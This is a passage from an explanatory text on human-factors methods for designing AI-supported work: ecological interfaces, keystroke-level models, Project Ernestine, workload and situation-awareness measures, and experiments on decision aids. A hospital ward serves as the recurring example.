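| Work domain analysis | Purposes, resources and physical limits | The information a display needs, whatever happens to the patient |
| Control task analysis | What has to be done in situations that recur | The decisions in a night round, set out on a decision ladder |
| Strategies analysis | Different ways of doing each task | Options such as following trends or checking one organ after another |
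| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who could do each task, and how they could share it | Possible divisions of work among nurses, doctors and software |
| Worker competencies analysis | What people need to know and be able to do | Requirements for training, and for the form of the display |

Analysts don't decide who will do a task until the fourth phase. If they began with "the nurse checks the trend", they might never consider giving that job to a computer. For the same reason, they include strategies that nobody currently uses. A nurse with ten patients has no time to compare each one with hundreds of similar cases, but software could make that comparison practical.

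Researchers long concentrated on the first phase, and most of the experimental evidence comes from displays designed with it. Other teams have used the method to plan training, compare designs for new equipment and organise military crews. Naikar writes that this work influenced real projects but that researchers had not tested its results in controlled studies.

### Turning the model into a display

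Ecological interface design is a method for turning the hierarchy into a display. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies people together with their surroundings. The hierarchy determines what the display contains, and Rasmussen's three levels of control guide how it looks. Operators should be able to act directly on on-screen objects, which supports practised routine. Each constraint should have its own visible shape, so operators can respond to the shape by rule. The display should show how the levels of the hierarchy connect, to help operators reason about unfamiliar problems.

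A display for the grey patient could show blood flow as a rectangle. Its width would be his heart rate and its height the blood pumped per beat, so its area would be the total flow. Suppose his heart normally beats 70 times a minute and pumps 70 millilitres each time, or 4.9 litres a minute. Then he bleeds, and each beat pumps only 50 millilitres. His heart would have to beat 98 times a minute to maintain the flow, but the beta blocker holds it at 70, so the flow falls to 3.5 litres a minute. An ordinary monitor would still show a normal pulse of 70, while the rectangle on the ecological display would have shrunk by more than a quarter.

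### Vicente's simulated process plant

The first major test used DURESS, a computer simulation of a small industrial plant. Pumps and valves supply water to two heated tanks, and the operator has to keep one at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting demand for water from both. *Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) compared two displays of the plant. The simpler one showed 16 readings from its physical parts, such as valve settings. The other added 18 readings for flows and for the balances of water and energy. It drew each balance as a funnel, with the inflow at the top and the outflow at the bottom. A wider bottom showed the operator that the tank should be emptying.

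Twelve participants were graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering, and 12 were graduate students who had never majored in science or engineering. The engineers had expert knowledge of the theory but had never run this plant. Everyone used both displays. They watched sequences of 25 to 30 seconds, then tried to remember all 34 values and say what had happened. The plant worked normally in some sequences, while others showed a leaking tank, a blocked valve or a change in incoming water temperature. Half the sequences mixed readings from different recordings, so the values didn't obey the laws of physics.

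On average, people diagnosed the plant more accurately with the fuller display. When they had to identify the exact type of event, 11 of the 12 engineers did better with it and none did worse. Among the other students, seven did better and four did worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second statistical test did not clearly show that engineers benefited more, so Vicente draws no firm conclusion about novices. But the pattern makes sense, because people who don't know what an energy balance means can't make much use of a display that shows one.

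However, people remembered the physical readings less accurately with the fuller display, probably because they had to divide their attention among twice as many numbers. Each person's score for each display came from only ten short sequences, and nobody controlled the plant. The experiment therefore shows that the display helped people interpret a fault, but not that it helped them fix one or carry out routine work.

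In later experiments, participants controlled the system themselves. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study in which participants started up, adjusted and shut down a newer version of DURESS, and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. Naikar reviewed a selection of experiments from several industries and found that ecological displays generally improved performance on complex or unusual tasks and did no harm on simple or routine ones. The advantage remained when researchers presented both the ecological and comparison displays only as text and numbers, so the choice of information seems to matter as well as its appearance. However, each field outside process control had only one or two experiments.

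### Nuclear control rooms

Students watching two water tanks are very different from a crew running a reactor. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) therefore tested the method in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, with six licensed crews from a plant of the same kind. They compared three displays for the turbine side of the plant: a computer version of the original wall panels, an improved version with extra graphics and trends, and an ecological display.

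Each crew worked through six scenarios, and written procedures covered the faults in only three of them. Lau and colleagues gave the operators separate scores for the five to ten minutes they spent monitoring the plant before the first alarm and the 30 to 40 minutes they spent dealing with the fault afterwards. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had agreed on beforehand, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

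The ecological display helped only with monitoring before the alarm when no procedure covered the fault. It made a negligible difference in the other three conditions. This result fits the theory's prediction that the display would help crews detect unexpected events, but not its prediction that the display would help them deal with those events after the alarm.

In the same research programme, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues measured situation awareness, or how well operators understood what was happening and what would happen next. The ecological display improved it only when crews couldn't rely on procedures.

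The sample was small, with only six crews, and each crew ran only one scenario for every combination of display and fault type, so a single bad run could affect the result. The expert who scored the operators watched them work and could presumably see which display they had. On the other hand, the crews had only about seven hours of training before the test, while the traditional display resembled panels from their own plant. With more practice, they might have benefited more from the ecological display.

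The claim that these displays help with new problems and do no harm in routine work is also difficult to test fairly. According to *Designing for Adaptation*, a fair test needs familiar and new scenarios that are otherwise identical, and the same measure of performance in both. The paper identified no experiment that met these conditions. Most studies measured performance in new situations by accuracy of diagnosis, which is hard to apply when there is no fault to diagnose.

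For a hospital, this evidence supports trying an ecological display where nurses watch for deterioration. It gives little reason to expect better treatment once the rapid response team has arrived. The hospital would also need to allow time for training, particularly for nurses who are less confident about physiology.

### Automation inside visible limits

Designers can use the same approach for automation, by showing the limits that a machine's plan has to stay within. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (Naikar and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from military transport. The computer's schedules were usually out of date by the time planners saw them, because the commander's priorities had changed. Another research team let planners adjust the computer's limits and add their own schedules. The planners then considered a wider range of options than they might have thought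 of alone.

Air traffic control has taken this idea furthest. A solution-space display shows a controller which headings, speeds or routes would keep an aircraft safely apart from the others, and the controller chooses any of them. In experiments, such displays have helped controllers, though the controllers' choices were not always efficient and often not the best available. The upper airspace control centre in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, began using one of these displays in 2024.

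Existing displays mostly handle simple changes, such as a detour with one turning point. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, developed a program that plans longer detours within the same visible limits. It works in three steps:

1. It divides the airspace into a grid of squares 2.5 nautical miles wide.
2. It finds every square the aircraft could fly straight to without turning more than 60 degrees, entering a closed area, coming within 5 nautical miles of another aircraft or arriving more than five minutes late.
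3. It moves to the square that promises the shortest flight and repeats the search from there, with up to five turning points, until it reaches the exit.

The program can display the squares it considered, the branches it tried and the regions that other aircraft make unsafe. A controller who wonders why it rejected a shorter route can look for the conflict. In principle, this is more useful than a bare recommendation because the controller can check the plan against the constraints the program used.

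Zou and colleagues tested several versions of the program in simulated Dutch airspace, using 50 random traffic patterns with and without a closed area. With 20 aircraft at the same altitude, their preferred version found a safe route for 98.95 per cent of aircraft and took an average of 3.2 milliseconds for each. With only one turning point allowed, it succeeded for 91.25 per cent. The traffic was deliberately difficult, with up to about 100 crossing points before the program changed any routes. The preferred version still failed for about one aircraft in every five traffic patterns, and a controller would have to deal with those cases.

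No controllers took part in these tests. The researchers used discussions with controllers to set one of the limits, and they cite earlier evidence that pictures of a planning program's search can help people understand it. But they distinguish between being able to inspect a program's steps and understanding the program, and they tested only how well it plans. A controller with a few seconds to act may not have time to follow a search with many branches. Experiments would need to show whether controllers notice bad plans sooner with this display than with a simple recommendation.

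### Teams that reorganise themselves

Most models of automation describe one person working with one machine. Some list what people and machines each do better and divide the tasks accordingly. Others place automation on a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. Naikar and colleagues argue that both approaches miss how teams work when conditions change.

Their evidence comes from field studies. On American aircraft carriers, researchers found a strict chain of command during routine operations. When work became more complicated, junior staff made critical decisions without asking for approval, and people changed roles as needed. Nobody had planned these arrangements. On another Navy ship, ten people worked together to establish its position. When the gyrocompass failed, they had to divide the work differently, so a detailed record of their normal routine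 would have been a poor guide to designing equipment for that day.

Naikar and colleagues use ambulance dispatch to show what this could mean for AI. Suppose one caller has a broken leg and another is having a heart attack. The software sends the nearest suitable crew to each. A dispatcher notices that the crew heading for the broken leg is closer to the heart attack than the other crew, and sends both ambulances to the heart attack so that help arrives sooner. Later, a driver finds a road blocked and cuts across a golf course, and the software works out a new route. The dispatcher, driver and software all contribute to the plan, and none of them could have worked it out beforehand.

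To support this, a designer should use cognitive work analysis to identify everyone who could do a task, instead of assigning it permanently to one person or machine. On the ward, a second nurse might watch the other patients while the first stays with the man who looks grey. The AI's warnings about those patients should then go to the second nurse. If the designer had assumed one nurse and one screen, the warnings might go to somebody too busy to respond.

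The field studies are good evidence that human teams reorganise, but they don't show that teams including AI can do it equally well. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated their approach for such teams, and that researchers still need to work out how people and machines would communicate as roles change. The dispatch example is hypothetical. Flexible roles can also leave it unclear who is responsible for a decision, a problem covered in the later section on human oversight.

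### Objections to the method

Cognitive work analysis takes a lot of time and skill. Naikar, who supports it, says that it is hard to learn and do well, and that few companies had adopted ecological displays by 2011. A full analysis of a hospital would be much larger than an analysis of one nurse and one monitor. Naikar and colleagues suggest using less detail. After an extensive analysis to design teams for military aircraft, they felt that the final design depended mostly on their broad picture of the work. They can't be sure, because the detailed analysis may have given them that picture.

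Results also depend on the analyst. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that the choice of levels depends partly on the analyst's knowledge and interests. One analyst might treat a patient's comfort as a purpose of the ward, while another treats it as a means to recovery, and their displays could give it very different prominence. Other people can't check a model of a hospital's priorities the way they can check a model of the heart against physiology.

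Critics can also object that the method is hard to prove wrong. An abstraction hierarchy doesn't predict what a nurse will do, and if a display fails, its designers can blame the graphics or a poor analysis. The best answer is to test specific displays against good alternatives and accept the failures. Lau and colleagues did this, and one of the theory's main predictions failed. The method's uses in training and team design need similar tests before anyone can say how well they work.

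The most practical objection is that a display can show only the constraints that its designers know about and its sensors can measure. Zou and colleagues' program ignores the time an aircraft takes to turn and assumes that other aircraft will follow their expected paths, so a route that looks safe on the screen may pass too close to another aircraft. The researchers suggest adding a margin to the minimum distance, though this would lengthen delays. A wrong reading from a faulty sensor can also look just like a broken constraint. In the tank example, the missing 3 litres could mean a leak or a bad flow meter, and the operator would have to find out which.

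On an ordinary ward, the main difficulty would be missing measurements. Ward monitors usually show the pulse but not how much blood each beat pumps, which the display for the grey patient needs. A designer might fill the gap by assuming the normal 70 millilitres per beat. The screen would then show a healthy flow of 4.9 litres a minute when the real flow had fallen to 3.5, and that figure might reassure the nurse more than the pulse alone would. Designers should mark estimates clearly and leave a blank where a guess could hide the problem.

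## Predicting task time, workload and awareness

A hospital choosing between two screens needs to know how long nurses will take to use each one and whether they will have enough attention left for their patients. Researchers can't predict either from an abstraction hierarchy. Since the early 1980s, they have predicted task times by breaking a task into small actions and adding up their times, often before anyone has built the screen. Workload and awareness have been harder to predict, and researchers still disagree about what those terms mean.

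### GOMS and the keystroke-level model

The psychologists Stuart Card and Thomas Moran and the computer scientist Allen Newell developed GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules). "Operators" here are elementary actions, such as pressing a key, not people. Suppose a nurse's goal is to record that a patient is at high risk. One method is to click a button, and another is to type a code. A selection rule might be that nurses type the code when their hands are already on the keyboard.

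The simplest version of GOMS is the keystroke-level model. The analyst chooses one method, lists every action in it and adds up standard times. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, recommends these values:

| Action | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Pressing a key (average typist who isn't a secretary) | 0.28 |
| Pointing to something with the mouse | 1.1 |
| Clicking the mouse | 0.2 |
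| Moving a hand between mouse and keyboard | 0.4 |
| A routine mental step, such as finding an item on the screen or checking an entry | 1.2 |
| Waiting for the computer | Depends on the system |

Kieras uses a short calculation to compare two ways to delete a computer file, with a surprising result. Dragging the file to the bin takes 3.5 seconds of physical action, while a new "delete" command in a menu would take 4.8 because it needs an extra mouse movement. With mental steps included, dragging takes an experienced user about 5.9 seconds and a new user who checks every step 12.6.

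Deciding where the mental steps belong is the hardest part, because the analyst has to guess how people think about the task. Kieras advises analysts to follow the same rules for every design they compare, since consistency matters more than getting each step exactly right.

### Accepting or overriding an AI's suggestion

Suppose the ward nurse has just seen the grey patient and goes to the computer. Without AI, the nurse selects a risk level, types "greyer than at midnight" and saves the entry. With AI, the screen already shows a suggested level. The nurse can accept it with one click, or first open a panel that lists four reasons for it. To override the suggestion, the nurse clicks a button and fills in the same form used without AI.

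| What the nurse does | Mental steps | Point and click | Hand movements | Keys | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records a judgement unaided | 3 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 14.7 |
| Accepts the suggestion without checking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Checks the reasons, then accepts | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Checks the reasons, then overrides | 8 | 5 | 2 | 23 | 23.3 |

In the first row, the three mental steps are deciding on the level, choosing the words and checking the entry. Checking the AI takes six mental steps: reading the suggestion, reading each of the four reasons, and deciding whether to agree.

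If the nurse checks every suggestion and overrides a share p of them, the average time is 9.8 × (1 − p) + 23.3 × p seconds. This is less than the unaided time of 14.7 seconds as long as the nurse overrides fewer than about 36 per cent of the suggestions. That threshold is sensitive to the standard times used. DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* gives 1.35 seconds for a mental step and 0.2 seconds for a key, which lowers the threshold to 22 per cent.

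Compared with working unaided, a nurse who checks every suggestion and overrides one in ten saves about 3.6 seconds per patient, while a nurse who accepts them all without checking saves 12.2 seconds. A hospital that judged the AI by time at the screen would therefore reward nurses for not checking its suggestions.

The calculation also leaves out problem-solving. Kieras's 1.2 seconds covers only routine thoughts, so it doesn't apply to working out whether a beta blocker is hiding signs of bleeding. If one suggestion in ten sends the nurse back to the bedside for a minute, that adds an average of 6 seconds per patient and cancels the saving. The minute may be well worth it, but the model can't show that because it doesn't measure the quality of the work. It also leaves out fatigue and interruptions, according to Usability BoK, a reference guide for designers, and both are common on a ward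 at night.

### Project Ernestine

The best-known test of GOMS took place at New England Telephone, which in the late 1980s was considering new workstations for the operators who connected calls and arranged billing. The company handled so many calls that saving one second on each would be worth about $3 million a year to its parent company, NYNEX. The new workstation had a modern graphical display, a better keyboard layout and fewer keystrokes for most types of call.

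*The Precis of Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1992) reports that the manufacturer predicted the new workstation would save 2 seconds per call. The full report, *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993), gives a simple estimate of 4.1 seconds, based on the keystrokes removed and the faster display. That estimate looks too high, since the changes the report lists could save at most 2 seconds on any call.

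Gray and colleagues built a more detailed model of telephone operators' calls. Operators listen, talk, read and type at the same time, so adding up the time for every action would overestimate the call's length. The researchers charted the actions in each call, with lines showing which ones had to wait for others. The longest chain of dependent actions, called the critical path, determines how long the call takes. For example, if a customer talks for ten seconds while the operator types for six, typing two seconds faster doesn't shorten the call.

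The researchers made charts for 15 types of call on each workstation. They based the charts for the old workstation on videotapes of operators at work, and those for the new one only on the manufacturer's specifications and procedures, without watching anyone use it. Their model predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call than the old one.

Meanwhile, NYNEX ran a four-month field trial in which 24 experienced operators on each workstation handled real calls. Operators on the new workstation improved during the first month and then levelled off. Over the last three months, they were 0.65 seconds slower per call than those on the old one, a difference that would have cost the company almost $2 million a year.

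The charts showed that most of the keystrokes the designers had removed were not on the critical path, because operators had made them while customers were talking. In one type of call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning but added one at the end, when the operator was not waiting for anything else. The biggest problem was the display. It filled the whole screen faster but showed the first line 0.57 seconds later, which delayed the start of every call because operators needed that line to know which greeting to use.

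Conversation averaged 64 per cent of the critical path on the old workstation and typing only 6 per cent, so even a perfect keyboard could have saved very little time. Gray concluded in *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* that an earlier analysis would have led the company to redesign the task instead of the workstation. For instance, operators could have told customers how to make their next call quicker while a phone was ringing.

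The close match between 0.63 and 0.65 was partly luck. For eight of the 15 types of call, the predicted length was wrong by more than 20 per cent, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. Each prediction came from a single scripted call, and in one of them the customer talked far more than most. But the model got the overall direction right when everyone else had it wrong, and it correctly predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15 types.

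The method also suited telephone operators' work unusually well, because they handled familiar calls by practised routine and rarely made errors. Some of a ward nurse's work is similarly routine, such as entering vital signs, but this kind of model can't predict how long the nurse will take to understand an unfamiliar illness.

Hospitals can still use the critical path to predict whether software will change how soon help arrives. If a nurse usually waits 20 minutes for a doctor to ring back, saving 12 seconds of typing during that wait won't bring help any sooner. But if nurses have to see the AI's score before they call, and it takes 30 seconds to appear, the software will delay every call.

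### What workload means

Workload is demand relative to capacity, so it depends on both the person and the task. Calculating a drug dose may be a heavy load for a student and a light one for an experienced nurse. Difficulty depends only on the task, and calculating a dose is harder than taking a temperature. Effort is how hard the person tries. A tired nurse may put little effort into a demanding task and do it badly. Stress is a reaction to pressure or threat, which a nurse can feel while waiting for a worrying test result, even with no task to do.

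The simplest measure of workload divides the time a person's tasks require by the time available. If a person has 75 minutes of work to do in the next hour, the ratio is 1.25, and some of the work will be late or left undone. Designers can use task times predicted with GOMS to calculate the ratio before anyone uses a new system.

The ratio treats all tasks as if people did them one at a time. The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed multiple-resource theory, which explains why some tasks are easier to do together than others. People have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, for words and spatial information, and for understanding something and responding to it. Two tasks interfere more when they need the same capacity. A nurse can adjust an oxygen valve while listening to a colleague, but will struggle to read an AI's written explanation while listening, because reading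 and listening both involve understanding words. A small graph of the patient's breathing would probably interfere less with listening.

Researchers often measure workload with questionnaires, most commonly the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they performed, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high rating means a higher load on every scale. In the original version, people also compare the six in pairs to show which mattered most, and the researcher weights the ratings accordingly. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average.

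Designers should look at the six ratings separately, because a plain average can hide the source of a problem. Suppose one nurse rates mental demand at 90 and physical demand at 20, another gives the opposite ratings, and they agree on everything else. Their averages are the same, but the first nurse may need clearer information and the second may need help lifting patients.

### When there is too little to do

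A low workload can also cause problems, because people with little to do may lose concentration or lose track of what is happening. Suppose an AI takes over the routine checks, leaving the nurse with six minutes of work an hour, a ratio of 0.1. The AI then warns that a patient is deteriorating, and the nurse has six minutes to act. Examining the patient and calling for help takes four minutes, but the nurse hasn't seen this patient for three hours and needs another five to find out what has changed. The ratio is now 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5. If the nurse had been doing the routine checks, it would have been 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.7.

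The nurse's average workload for the night would still look very low. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI makes the job manageable should measure workload during emergencies as well as over the whole shift.

### Measuring situation awareness

The best-known account of situation awareness, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The ward nurse notices that a patient is breathing faster, understands that this could be an early sign of sepsis, and expects his blood pressure to fall.

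Researchers can measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop a simulation without warning, hide the screens, ask questions such as "Which patient's breathing has changed?" and compare the answers with what was really happening. Researchers can also ask questions while the person keeps working and time the answers, which avoids stopping the task but adds to the workload. A third method is to ask people to rate their own awareness, although someone who has missed a problem may not realise it.

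*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examined earlier reviews from several fields and found that probing techniques such as SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity but were harder to use. For example, a hospital could stop a simulated emergency to ask questions, but not a real one.

Workload and awareness can affect each other. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people using uncrewed vehicles for inspections. A quiet ward can also reduce awareness, as with the nurse who had not seen the patient since midnight, so designers can't assume that less work always means more awareness.

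### Whether AI reduces work or moves it into checking

The keystroke calculation suggests that AI can either save time or add it, depending on how often people check its output and how often they disagree with it. In Roudiere and Lento's trial, for example, employees finished their reports much faster with a language model but had to proofread them for invented content. A delay in office work rarely harms anyone, but a nurse may have to check the AI's output just when a patient needs help.

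Automated warnings already create a lot of checking in hospitals. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites reports of up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, and reports that 85 to 99.4 per cent of alarms in clinical settings are false or invalid. Staff who hear so many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones. An AI that added its own warnings could make this worse, while one that reliably filtered the existing alarms could save a lot of work.

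Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting how much checking people do to how busy they are. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who reviews an AI's warnings about cyberattacks while doing other demanding work. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels. When the sailor was busy, the system would handle minor warnings itself and show only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning. It would show more of the reasoning when the sailor had more time. A system on a hospital ward could use the number of new admissions and unanswered calls in a similar way.

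They hypothesise that such data predict how well people review warnings, but have not tested this. They also recognise that busy people might start approving whatever the system shows them. To counter this, the system would record every warning it handled alone and regularly require a person to review some of them. Those reviews also take time, so a fair test would have to subtract that from the time the system saves.

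### The dispute in *Ergonomics*

De Winter and Eisma (2024), two researchers at Delft University of Technology, argue in *Ergonomics & Human factors* that the field is losing credibility, partly because its best-known concepts, workload and situation awareness, are poorly defined and predict little. The journal *Ergonomics* published the paper in October 2024. Ten commentaries followed, and the two researchers replied in June 2025.

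Their criticism of workload starts with the NASA-TLX. Textbooks distinguish workload from task demands, effort and performance, yet the questionnaire asks about these things and reports the answers as workload. Other measures, such as reaction times and physical signs, agree only weakly with one another, which is a reason to doubt that they all measure the same thing. However, workload may have several parts that vary separately. In that case, researchers should report which part each test measures instead of calling them all "workload".

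The debate over situation awareness is mainly about how well it predicts performance. De Winter and Eisma, in *Ergonomics and human factors* (2025), their reply to the commentaries, cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.26. Squaring this figure shows that awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. Endsley and Sasangohar, in *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), cite Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies, which found an average correlation of 0.46 for objective measures, or about 21 per cent of the differences. They say the lower estimate doesn't take into account which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. For example, a nurse's knowledge of one patient's breathing shouldn't predict how quickly the nurse enters another patient's temperature.

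The higher figure may be inflated, because researchers are more likely to report a correlation when it is statistically significant. Endsley developed both the theory and SAGAT, so she also has a stake in the result. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, again found a moderate positive relationship. The relationship may be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, and an ordinary correlation can understate the strength of a curved relationship.

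A stronger correlation would not settle the dispute. De Winter and Eisma point out that self-ratings of almost anything, including confidence, usually correlate with performance at between 0.2 and 0.5. To show that awareness is a useful concept, researchers would need to find that it predicts performance better than simpler explanations such as distraction or forgetfulness. This objection is stronger against self-ratings than against questions with right answers, because a nurse who can't say which patient has got worse lacks knowledge the job requires.

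According to de Winter and Eisma, some commentators thought the concepts were valid but sometimes misapplied, while others agreed that the concepts had a weak theoretical basis. Commentators Guy Walker and Philip Greening thought the original critique was not bold enough. In *As some things fade, others amplify* (2026), Salmon writes that the discipline should be more relevant than ever, but concedes that it isn't.

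The two sides also disagree about the field's warnings on automation. De Winter and Eisma say that Tesla ignored these warnings for years with no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents. Endsley and Sasangohar mention recalls and documented deaths, and reply that nobody has the data to compare accident rates with and without Tesla's system under similar conditions. Without that comparison, we can't tell from Tesla's record which side is right.

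De Winter and Eisma are also suspicious of systems thinking, which explains performance by the interactions among people, equipment and organisations. They worry that if everything is connected to everything else, no experiment can prove the theory wrong. Their criticism extends to cognitive work analysis. It is fair when an analysis produces only a diagram, but Lau and colleagues tested a specific prediction about ecological displays and found that part of it failed. Project Ernestine also modelled the customer, operator and machine together, and made a numerical prediction that the field trial could have contradicted.

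Some researchers would prefer to predict performance from large amounts of data with AI, without explanatory concepts such as workload. This could work well for choosing between finished designs. But when the first results of the Ernestine trial showed that the new workstation was slower, people assumed that something was wrong with the trial. They changed their minds because the model showed where the time went. The model also showed designers what to change, which a prediction without an explanation could not have done.

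The critics' most useful advice is to describe exactly what a study measured. A hospital testing a new screen can report that nurses noticed a change in breathing two minutes earlier, or that they rated time pressure lower, without settling what situation awareness is. De Winter and Eisma don't object to such measurements.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

De Winter and Eisma also tested whether an AI could predict the result of a human experiment. In 1949 the psychologist Walter Grether had tested how quickly and accurately 176 people could read nine designs of aircraft altimeter. De Winter and Eisma showed drawings of the nine dials to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to rate each one from 0 to 100 on eight statements about its design. They repeated this 475 times and averaged the ratings. The averages correlated strongly with the error rates and reading times in Grether's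 experiment.

The model therefore roughly reproduced which dials people found easy or hard, but it did not reproduce the act of reading them, because it produced opinions about the designs and never had to take a reading under time pressure. The sample was also only nine dials, and querying the same model 475 times doesn't make the sample larger. The variation between the model's answers also doesn't show how much people differ from one another.

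The model may also have seen Grether's results, or later work based on them, during training. De Winter and Eisma acknowledge this but think that people often exaggerate such objections. Researchers could check by having a model predict how new dials will perform in tests whose results it can't have seen. Gray and colleagues met this condition because they built their models of the telephone workstation without knowing the field trial's results.

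Simulating a nurse at work is harder than simulating the participants in the altimeter study. Grether's participants read drawings of dials on paper, with nothing else to attend to. A simulated nurse would also have to get tired, lose track of patients after an interruption, and miss a warning while busy with something else. A language model can describe all of these, but a hospital would need to check whether the simulated nurses made the same errors at the same times of night as real nurses.

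For now, a hospital could use a language model to check twenty possible screens for obvious faults, use keystroke times to compare the best few, and test the final two with nurses in a simulator. It should also test one or two of the rejected screens to find out whether the model ruled out a good design.

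## Designing decision aids around expert reasoning

Keystroke times and workload ratings help a hospital choose between finished screens, but designers first have to decide what kind of help a screen should give. For the grey patient, it could give an answer, such as "internal bleeding likely, call the surgeon", or it could support the nurse's reasoning by showing how the patient's urine output has fallen since midnight and noting that a beta blocker can hide a fast pulse. Designers have argued about this choice since the first expert systems, and experiments have tested parts of the argument.

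### An answer or a tool

*Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) describes a typical session with an expert system. The user started the program, gathered the data it required, and received a solution, sometimes with a justification, then accepted or overrode the solution. Designers judged the program by how often its solutions were right. They left the user to gather the data and catch bad solutions because the program could do neither.

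Woods doubted that people could reliably catch a program's bad solutions. They could solve the problem independently and compare answers, but then the program would save them no work. He quoted an account of software that lays out a circuit's wiring but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the software put everything else where it did, and so has to rethink the whole layout.

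The user is also responsible for the decision but has little real authority over it. A nurse who wrongly overrides the AI may face harder questions than one who followed it, so overriding can seem too risky. Other users may protect themselves by finding reasons to reject all of the AI's advice. By contrast, when a doctor refers a patient to a specialist, the specialist usually takes on both authority and responsibility.

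Woods wanted designers to build a joint cognitive system, in which people and machines form one unit judged by its combined performance. Suppose a nurse alone judges 75 per cent of patients correctly and an AI alone judges 85 per cent correctly. If the nurse accepts every AI judgement, the pair also gets 85 per cent right. The pair does better only if the nurse's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. A designer who raises the AI's accuracy to 87 per cent but removes the information nurses use to spot its errors could therefore make the pair less accurate.

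In a joint system, a warning is evidence for the nurse to weigh, and its value depends on how readily the AI gives one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating. An AI that flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others gives 114 warnings, of which 16, or about one in seven, are right. If the hospital lowered the warning threshold so that the same AI caught 95 per cent, the AI might also flag 32 per cent of the others. Only 19 of its 333 warnings, or about one in 18, would then be right. Each warning would be much weaker evidence that a patient was deteriorating, even though the AI would be no worse at distinguishing ill patients from well ones.

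Woods accepted that some decisions should be automatic, for instance where the work is too dangerous for people. But his main example in 1985 was a hypothetical program, so he still needed evidence from people using real ones.

### Technicians and a fault-finding program

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program chose the tests, and the technicians carried them out and entered the results. The work often didn't go as the program's designers had expected, for example when a technician misunderstood an instruction or entered a wrong reading.

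Technicians who simply followed the program had trouble recovering from these problems. Those who used their own idea of the fault to steer the program did better. However, nobody had assigned the technicians to either approach, so those who steered the program may just have been more skilled. An experiment that gave similar people different designs could separate these explanations.

### Flight plans that came too early

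Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran such an experiment with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to decide how to reroute four flights around bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program:

- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
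- In the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, pilots had all these tools, but the computer suggested a route as soon as the case began.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to produce a poor suggestion from the computer. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call this kind of weakness brittleness, which can arise because designers can't anticipate every situation. Pilots know that storms in Texas are unpredictable, so they had the knowledge to reject the route.

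| Version | Chose the computer's sound route in case 1 | Explored different directions in case 3 | Chose the poor eastern route in case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out alternatives to its suggestion in detail, more than in either other group. Several drew a route to the west, saw moderate turbulence near the end and rejected it. They then went back to the suggested eastern route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

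Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. In the first case, the design affected how the pilots thought about the route. Pilots who drew a route one leg at a time had to zoom in on the point where they would turn past the storm. There they saw how close the shorter route came to the storm, and most chose to stay further away in case the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a complete route usually looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

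The experiment gives stronger evidence that the design changed how pilots planned than that it caused bad plans. The difference between the groups in the first case was unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the third case, one bad choice out of ten against four out of ten, could easily be due to chance. By a standard test, a difference at least that large would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if the designs had no effect.

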